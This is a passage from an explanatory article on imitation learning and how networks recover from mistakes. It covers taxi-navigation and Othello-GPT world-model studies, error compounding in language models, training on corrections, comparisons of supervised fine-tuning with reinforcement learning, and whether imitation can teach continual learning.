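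For new pairs of starts and destinations, all three networks gave valid directions at least 96 per cent of the time. The one trained on shortest paths found the shortest path in 97 per cent of cases. The team then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, software replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach. The table gives the percentage of rides with valid directions throughout, and the compression score, where 1 is perfect.

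| Training routes | Compression | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Routes in the shortest-path data average just under 40 turns. If software replaces 1 per cent of turns, about 68 per cent of rides of that length contain no detour. The network completed 69 per cent of rides, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. Like the data from drivers who never left the middle of their lane, the shortest-path data contained almost no examples of how to continue after a detour.

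Random walks are poor demonstrations of how to reach a destination, but they include routes that no efficient driver would take. The random-walk network also had 39 times as much training data as the shortest-path network, measured in turns and other symbols, and was 17 times as large. Neither difference is likely to be the main reason it handled detours better. The network trained on shortest paths with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much data as the one trained on plain shortest paths, but it performed no better on detours. This is among the clearest evidence that networks learn to recover from varied demonstrations rather than from more demonstrations of the same kind.

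Even the random-walk network failed the compression test half the time. The team also drew the map implied by 6,400 of its routes, using a program that followed real streets and invented one only when a route could not otherwise continue. The map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over others. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so the team concluded that the network had learned an incoherent map.

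Othello-GPT's results on the same tests were different. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and at least 96 per cent of its games stayed legal even when software replaced half of its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when software replaced 10 per cent of its moves. The two datasets differ in variety much as random walks and shortest paths do, but the random-game dataset was also almost 180 times as large, and no intermediate dataset separates the effect of variety from that of size.

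### A board made of rules of thumb

A model can recover the board without a general method for computing it. Researchers who traced Othello-GPT's neurons in 2024 found many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares. When a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one neuron shifts the model's internal board towards B4, C4 and D4 belonging to that player. The same rule would make sense anywhere on the board, but this neuron applies it only there. It also responds in some cases where the conclusion is wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The researchers' best guess was that the network computes the board from a large collection of such heuristics.

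This is compatible with the editing results. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. Heuristics could carry out both steps. Whether the network uses heuristics or a general method matters for coverage, because a general method would work on any board, while local rules can fail wherever training gave too few examples of a pattern.

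Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, approached the question through what a network learns next. Their inductive-bias probe gives every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on a few labelled games, and examines its answers for others. They repeat this with many sets of labels and measure

R = P(same answer | same board)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different boards)

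A network that represents games by their boards should give the same answer whenever two games reach the same board, so R should be high. D should be high too, since different boards should often get different answers. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. An identical network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to generalise by board.

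The networks seemed to generalise by legal moves instead. They were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When fine-tuned to output the whole board, they often produced one that was wrong in places but still allowed exactly the right moves. Their earlier training had rewarded only predicting moves, and a partly correct board can be enough for that.

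A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems gave similar results. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, but when it was fine-tuned to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

These experiments measure how easily a network applies its knowledge to a new task. The edits show that Othello-GPT can use its internal board to choose moves and still not use it when learning unrelated labels. The edits are more relevant evidence for a clone that will only do the demonstrated task, while the inductive-bias results matter more for one that engineers intend to fine-tune.

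### A good map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged the claim that the taxi network had an incoherent map. They examined the internal activations of the network trained on random walks. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. Given the activations and a possible turn, linear probes also identified the next intersection in 89.2 per cent of cases, including for intersections left out of the probes' training.

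They then edited the network's internal representation of the taxi's position, moving it to another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit.

They attribute the strange routes to the network sometimes misrepresenting its current position, even though its map is good. The network encodes each of about 4,500 intersections as a direction in activation space, but most of the variation among them lies in only 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, and a signal for one intersection partly activates others. If the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the network may output a turn that exists only at that intersection.

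This happened mostly in situations that were rare in training. Training rides typically started 9 turns from their destination, whereas the rides used to draw the map started 32 turns away. States at least 60 turns into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of the test rides, but accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal turns. So even the data from which the model learned to recover from detours included too few of these states.

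When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every turn, the share of test rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With frequent forced detours, the success rate rose from 63.1 to only 71.9 per cent. Either losing track of the position doesn't explain every failure, or the correction was too crude.

They also suggest that the grouping by legal moves, which looked like a lack of understanding, can help the network recover from mistakes. The taxi network gives similar encodings to intersections where the same turns are possible. If it confuses two of them, the next turn is usually still legal, and its record of earlier positions can then correct the mistake.

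*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also supports the sceptics. It searched for legal chess games that would lead a network to predict an illegal move, and found them for every network tested, including those trained on random games. Some datasets and training methods made such games much rarer. In most of the networks, the board that probes could decode had no causal role in the choice of move. Karvonen's successful edits therefore don't show that every network uses the board that probes can decode from it.

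### What produces the map

Beckmann and colleagues also examined the networks trained on the other taxi routes. Those networks had learned which direction leads towards the destination, but not much of a map:

| Training routes | Intersections reliably decoded | Next intersection predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7 per cent | 23.5 per cent |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1 per cent | 12.2 per cent |
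| Random walks | 99.6 per cent | 89.2 per cent |

The last two networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their data. A network can imitate efficient routes fairly well using the direction of the destination and some information about common streets. To predict a random walk, it has to represent every possible turn at every intersection. Here the variety in the data produced the representation, so varied data and good representations are not fully separate explanations of why imitation generalises.

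The training objective also affects the map a network learns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random walks but also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, much as BYOL-γ does for robots in mazes, and obtained a more consistent map. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two smaller networks, this addition raised the accuracy of predicting the next intersection from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent, but success with forced detours rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent, so a better map doesn't guarantee better recovery.

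Being able to decode the position from a network guarantees even less. The original taxi study decoded the current intersection correctly 91 per cent of the time from the network trained on shortest paths, but a single detour usually made that same network fail. The 91 per cent is an average over positions on ordinary test rides, where the network had not yet made a mistake. To explain success in a new situation, researchers need to show that the network still encodes the situation correctly and that its choice depends on that encoding. The edits to Othello-GPT come closest to showing this, but they supplied the correct board instead of leaving the network to work it out.

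Othello and Manhattan are also closed worlds. Every game uses the same 64 squares, and the random walks covered nearly all of the streets. A network that has learned Manhattan from these walks can find new routes through it, but it has no map of Brooklyn. A household robot in an unfamiliar kitchen is more like that network in Brooklyn than in Manhattan.

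## Language models: imitating text that contains mistakes and corrections

The networks trained on Othello moves and taxi directions predict the next symbol in a recorded sequence. A large language model does the same with human writing, so the people who wrote its training text are its demonstrators. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training on these pairs is behaviour cloning with discrete actions and the logarithmic loss, which is the setting of Foster and colleagues' guarantee.

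During training, a language model always continues text that a person wrote, but when it generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of the text it continues. Suppose it is commenting on a chess game and writes that White has lost the queen when the queen is still on the board. It must then continue a text unlike nearly any chess book, and if it treats the claim as true, its later comments will be wrong too. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) treats it as an imitation learning problem and uses the field's regret bounds to analyse how errors accumulate.

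Published text also contains few examples of recovering from mistakes, because writers usually delete the mistakes they notice, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*. In this respect, it is like recordings of a driver who never leaves the middle of the lane.

A network that has had only this training is called a base model. Most people use models that have been trained further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is still behaviour cloning, the network learns from selected demonstrations, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A current model's success at a long task is therefore weak evidence of what imitation alone can do.

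### Does every token risk ruining the text?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that models which write one token at a time cannot produce long outputs reliably. If each token is wrong with probability e and errors cannot be repaired, a text of H tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ᴴ. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that probability is about 37 per cent for 100 tokens, the example in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

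The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, so the dispute is about whether errors really are independent and impossible to recover from. LeCun himself described independence as a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Even a small chance of recovery changes the result. Let sₙ be the probability that the working is right after n steps, ε the probability that a step goes wrong, and c the highest probability that a step from a wrong result leads back to the right one. *Faith and Fate* (2023) shows that

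sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁)

As n grows, this limit approaches c/(c + ε). If ε = 0.01, it falls to zero without recovery (c = 0), as LeCun's formula does, but stays above 90 per cent for problems of any length when c = 0.1. The recoveries considered in *Faith and Fate* are lucky ones, for which c would be small, but a model that checks its work could have a much larger c.

Errors can also make later errors more likely, which makes the independence assumption too optimistic. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + k)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate when the text contains no earlier mistakes and k measures the influence of earlier mistakes. With q = 0.001 and k = 0.01, the rate rises to about 2 per cent by step 300. The sketch is only qualitative, and nobody has fitted these numbers to a real language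 model.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* suggests that a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error, citing a finding that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. If 90 tokens in a text of 1,000 each have a 1 per cent chance of error and the rest are safe, the whole text is correct about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 0.004 per cent if all 1,000 carried that risk. The probability still falls exponentially if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length.

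Some theoretical work, including *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), still assumes that later tokens can't undo an error. Current models don't fit that assumption well, because they write coherent text many pages long and routinely revise earlier statements. This is good evidence against LeCun's formula, which is meant to apply to any model that writes token by token, whatever its training. The evidence doesn't show where the models learned to make corrections.

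### Pretraining on mistakes and corrections

Ye and colleagues tested whether recorded corrections help, using school-level mathematics problems generated by a program. Each problem describes how quantities depend on one another and asks for one of them. The arithmetic is deliberately easy, so the difficulty lies in calculating the quantities in a valid order. The most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before finding the ones it depends on.

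To create examples of recovery, the program inserted such mistakes into correct solutions. With probability p, it began a step by naming a quantity that could not yet be calculated, then added a marker to retract it and wrote the correct step. All the models were trained from scratch on the same number of tokens, so a model with more mistakes in its data was trained on fewer problems.

The table gives accuracy on problems that need 23 operations, after training on problems that need at most 15. In the fine-tuning rows, the model trained first on error-free solutions and then on solutions with p = 0.2.

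| Training data | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Error-free solutions | 78.3 |
| Corrections from the start, p = 0.05 | 78.8 |
| Corrections from the start, p = 0.2 | 88.3 |
| Corrections from the start, p = 0.5 | 94.5 |
| Corrections only in fine-tuning, with LoRA | 59.4 to 78.3 |
| Corrections only in fine-tuning, all parameters | 88.6 |

The trained models mostly did not copy the mistakes along with the corrections. If p is 0.5 and a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, each correct option appears first 25 per cent of the time and each wrong one about 6 per cent, so a model that favours probable tokens will usually choose correctly. With p = 0.2, the models took back fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. It was generally unnecessary to remove the mistakes from the loss so that the models never learned to write them. As with low-temperature sampling in chess, favouring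 probable tokens works only if the mistakes are spread across different options.

Errors were much easier to detect than to correct. When a model trained on error-free solutions named a wrong quantity, Ye and colleagues could detect the error from the model's activations about 60 per cent of the time. They used a detector based on these activations to make the model rewrite suspect sentences, but this raised accuracy on one set of the hardest problems only from about 78 to 80 per cent. The model was sampling again from the same probabilities and had not learned what to do after a mistake.

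In the table, LoRA's restricted fine-tuning did not help on these problems even with plenty of data, but fine-tuning all the parameters did. The full fine-tuning run used twice as many training tokens in total, and Ye and colleagues describe it as essentially continued pretraining. They conclude that corrections should be included in pretraining, but the table supports a narrower claim. The amount of retraining seems to matter more than whether the model sees corrections during pretraining or afterwards.

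They also found a simple way to add corrections to real mathematics text, where no program can generate perfect mistakes. Without having to interpret the solution, software copies the start of a later step to an earlier point and then takes it back, which teaches the model not to skip ahead. With p = 0.1, this raised accuracy on the same problems to 88.3 per cent, but with p = 0.5 accuracy fell to 54.7 per cent. Some of the copied steps would have been valid where the software put them, so at high rates the data may have taught the model to reject good steps.

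### What reinforcement learning needs to find in the model

Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to correct its mistakes without recorded examples, because answers that recover from a mistake score higher. But it can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a base model backtracks once in a million attempts, there is about a 95 per cent chance that it never does so in 50,000 attempts.

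Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated why the same reinforcement learning helped one model much more than another. The models played Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches fairly often, whereas Llama rarely did.

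The team then fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained these behaviours, written by another model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at 30 to 35 per cent, so the benefit did not come from longer answers. Examples that showed the same behaviours but had only wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones. Further pretraining on web mathematics, filtered to contain more of these behaviours, also let Llama match Qwen's improvement.

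*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that base models could not produce meaningful backtracking because their pretraining data contained too little of it. The researchers first had to fine-tune them on backtracking examples built from search trees of attempted solutions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker study, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe improved Qwen's reasoning but failed on Llama, and attributes the difference to whether the model already corrected itself.

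*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) presents three examples of checking and backtracking by a Llama model that the researchers had trained only with reinforcement learning. This apparent counter-evidence is limited because they started from a version that had already learned to follow instructions, and three examples can't show that the behaviour was absent beforehand.

*Project Aletheia* (2026) fine-tuned small models on 496 logic-problem solutions that included recoverable errors. Only models trained this way detected and repaired contradictions, and they backtracked just 5 per cent of the time. Backtracking this rarely would do little for accuracy by itself, but it might be enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

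It is less clear whether reinforcement learning also creates new abilities. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) describes the view that it only amplifies what pretraining taught. The evidence for this view is that base models match or outperform their reinforcement-trained versions when given many attempts at each problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) offers a mechanism for this amplification. Its models learned to reason both forwards and backwards before reinforcement learning on two types of problem. Afterwards, the share of forward reasoning closely matched the share of problems that suited it. The models had apparently learned which strategy suited each problem, so a behaviour such as backtracking could become more common simply because more of the training problems call for it.

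### Memorising demonstrations or learning the task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found that reinforcement learning had a large advantage over supervised fine-tuning in new situations, which would not be expected if it mostly selects among existing abilities. They trained a model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules each time.

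The table gives success in per cent under the new rules, measured per step for navigation:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Further imitation improved the model under the original rules but made it worse than it had been at the start under the changed rules. Chu and colleagues still needed some fine-tuning first, because without it the format of the model's answers was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work.

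The failure could be explained by the demonstrations all using the same rules, since a model that reads the rules and one that ignores them would fit such data equally well. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using a similar card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They told a fine-tuned model to use numbers for its moves but scored it as if the old commands still applied. It succeeded 93 per cent of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instructions.

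They then tried two changes to the demonstrations. One replaced the command names with random words, different in every example and explained in the prompt. The other added a chain of thought, which is written reasoning before the answer. The table gives Sokoban success rates in per cent for a Qwen model trained on small puzzles with one box:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Numbers as commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
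|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Varied commands | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| Written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| Both | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varying the commands taught the model to read them but did not improve its results on harder puzzles, whereas written reasoning did. Imitation with both varied commands and written reasoning also matched or beat reinforcement learning on nearly every other test. The exception was a card game with five cards instead of four, in which a Llama model reached 37 per cent with reinforcement learning and 23 per cent with imitation.

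Two details weaken the case for imitation. A model already trained with reinforcement learning on each task wrote the reasoning, and the team kept only its correct answers. The reinforcement learning baseline was also poor in places. Llama solved only 43 per cent of the familiar Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, so its failures on new ones partly reflect unsuccessful training. Still, the results show that SFT need not lead to memorising, and that a lack of variety caused much of the original failure.

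Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, that comparisons usually give both methods the same questions but not the same number of answers. Reinforcement learning generates several answers to each question, eight in their case, while fine-tuning uses one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score across the twelve from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct answer per question scored lower.

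Fine-tuning on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, nearly matched reinforcement learning's performance. Adding some 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number reinforcement learning had produced, eliminated the remaining difference. The incorrect answers may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were sound. Another model identified 138 solution methods. The larger datasets contained more of the rare ones, and the fine-tuned models used these methods to solve more of the new problems. This supports the explanation based on variety, although the variety here is in ways of solving a problem.

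The source of the answers mattered too. With one answer per question, data from the reinforcement-trained version of the same model worked better than data from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. In the larger datasets, the best mixture took 90 per cent of its data from the reinforcement-trained model and 10 per cent from Qwen3-14B, and it beat reinforcement learning. So fine-tuning can pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but these results don't show that fine-tuning on human text could have found the same things. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the data, and proposes filtering demonstrations to narrow the gap between the two methods in models that work with images.

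### A teacher that scores the student's own text

Data from a model close to the learner is more likely to contain the situations the learner will reach. On-policy distillation goes further and trains on text the learner wrote itself. A smaller student model answers a question, and a stronger teacher model then goes through the answer, giving its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With π for the student and π* for the teacher, a common form of the loss is

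L = E[ Σₜ Σₐ π(a | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ln( π(a | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π*(a | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

where y₁…yₜ₋₁ is the student's own text before position t, and a runs over all possible next tokens. The inner sum is zero when the two models agree.

Suppose the student has just made an arithmetic mistake. The teacher assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a token that begins a correction and 40 per cent to one that carries on, whereas the student assigns them 1 and 99 per cent. The inner sum is then about 0.86, and training reduces it by making the correction more likely. If the student had learned only from the teacher's own answers, its training data would have included an example of this correction only if the teacher had made a similar mistake.

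This is DAgger with a language model as the labeller. It avoids the main difficulty with human labellers, because a teacher can score every token of a long answer in one pass. It also gives more detailed feedback than reinforcement learning with a single score per answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong. However, the teacher's probabilities may be unreliable when the student's text is very unlike its own. The method also doesn't always improve results, as Sriraman and colleagues' addition task showed.

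*BackPlay* (2026) tests more directly whether a model should learn from its own errors. It uses a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens at once over several rounds and can later replace some of them. The researchers trained the part that finds mistakes on either the model's real errors or random tokens, and kept everything else the same. On school mathematics problems, when the model wrote slowly, its accuracy was 76.7 per cent with training on real errors and 75.7 per cent with training on random tokens. When it wrote fastest, the figures were 59.5 and 49.4 per cent. Training on real errors helped most when the model made the most mistakes, which agrees with the reasoning behind DART's fitted noise.

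### Can a model imitate learning itself?

People can also overcome ignorance by studying a subject for months until they can do things they couldn't do before. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation can't pass on this ability to learn. In his thought experiment, a transformer learns to predict the moves of another program as that program teaches itself an Atari game over a million steps, repeatedly changing its own parameters to improve. Engineers then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it continue playing. Byrnes predicts that, unlike the original program, the transformer won't keep improving beyond what it was shown.

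Byrnes argues that a language model can imitate someone who has studied a subject for a month, but not the process by which years of study would change that person. To imitate that process, a transformer with frozen weights would have to reproduce, in its activations alone, the effect of millions of parameter changes in a different network. An ideal learner that searched through all possible programs could find the original learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer can only learn the best approximation its fixed computation allows. Byrnes accepts that a language model can imitate a few steps of learning, and he doesn't conclude that this limit stops language models from becoming extremely capable.

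A natural reply is that a language model can write notes. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps can build on each other before the model must output something. Writing down intermediate results and reading them back removes that limit. Byrnes answers that notes are just more text to understand. He imagines a model whose training data contained no linear algebra, with a linear algebra textbook in its input. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices, and rebuild that understanding from the beginning at each new token. He predicts the model would fail, though he notes nobody has run the experiment.

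One commenter responds that reinforcement learning could train a model to write notes that explain new ideas in terms the early layers already handle well. The remaining disagreement is about whether a network with fixed parameters could learn a deep new concept from any text. The commenter adds that automating AI research may not require such new concepts, since pretraining already covers most of those researchers use.

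Another commenter accepts the limit but attributes it to the transformer architecture rather than to imitation learning. A transformer with D layers can carry out only about D successive learning updates as it reads, however long its input is and whether it was trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning. A network that carries an internal state from each step to the next has no such limit. In a small demonstration, a third commenter trained such a network to imitate an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. Byrnes agrees that a large enough internal state could work in principle, but doubts that training would ever find such a solution for a complex learning algorithm.

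Engineers could instead keep updating a language model's parameters while people use it. Commenters mention a 2026 method from Sakana AI that turns a document directly into a small parameter update. Byrnes doesn't count this against his claim, because the lasting improvement would come from the updating procedure, not from imitation.

Researchers have trained transformers on the learning histories of other programs, and some report that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes objects that these studies don't separate learning the teacher program's strategies from learning its method of improving. A transformer trained on a whole history can improve faster than its teacher did just by using strategies from the end of that history. He proposes cutting off the training histories well before the teacher reaches its best performance. If the transformer then discovers better strategies than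 any in its data, it has learned the teacher's method of improving.
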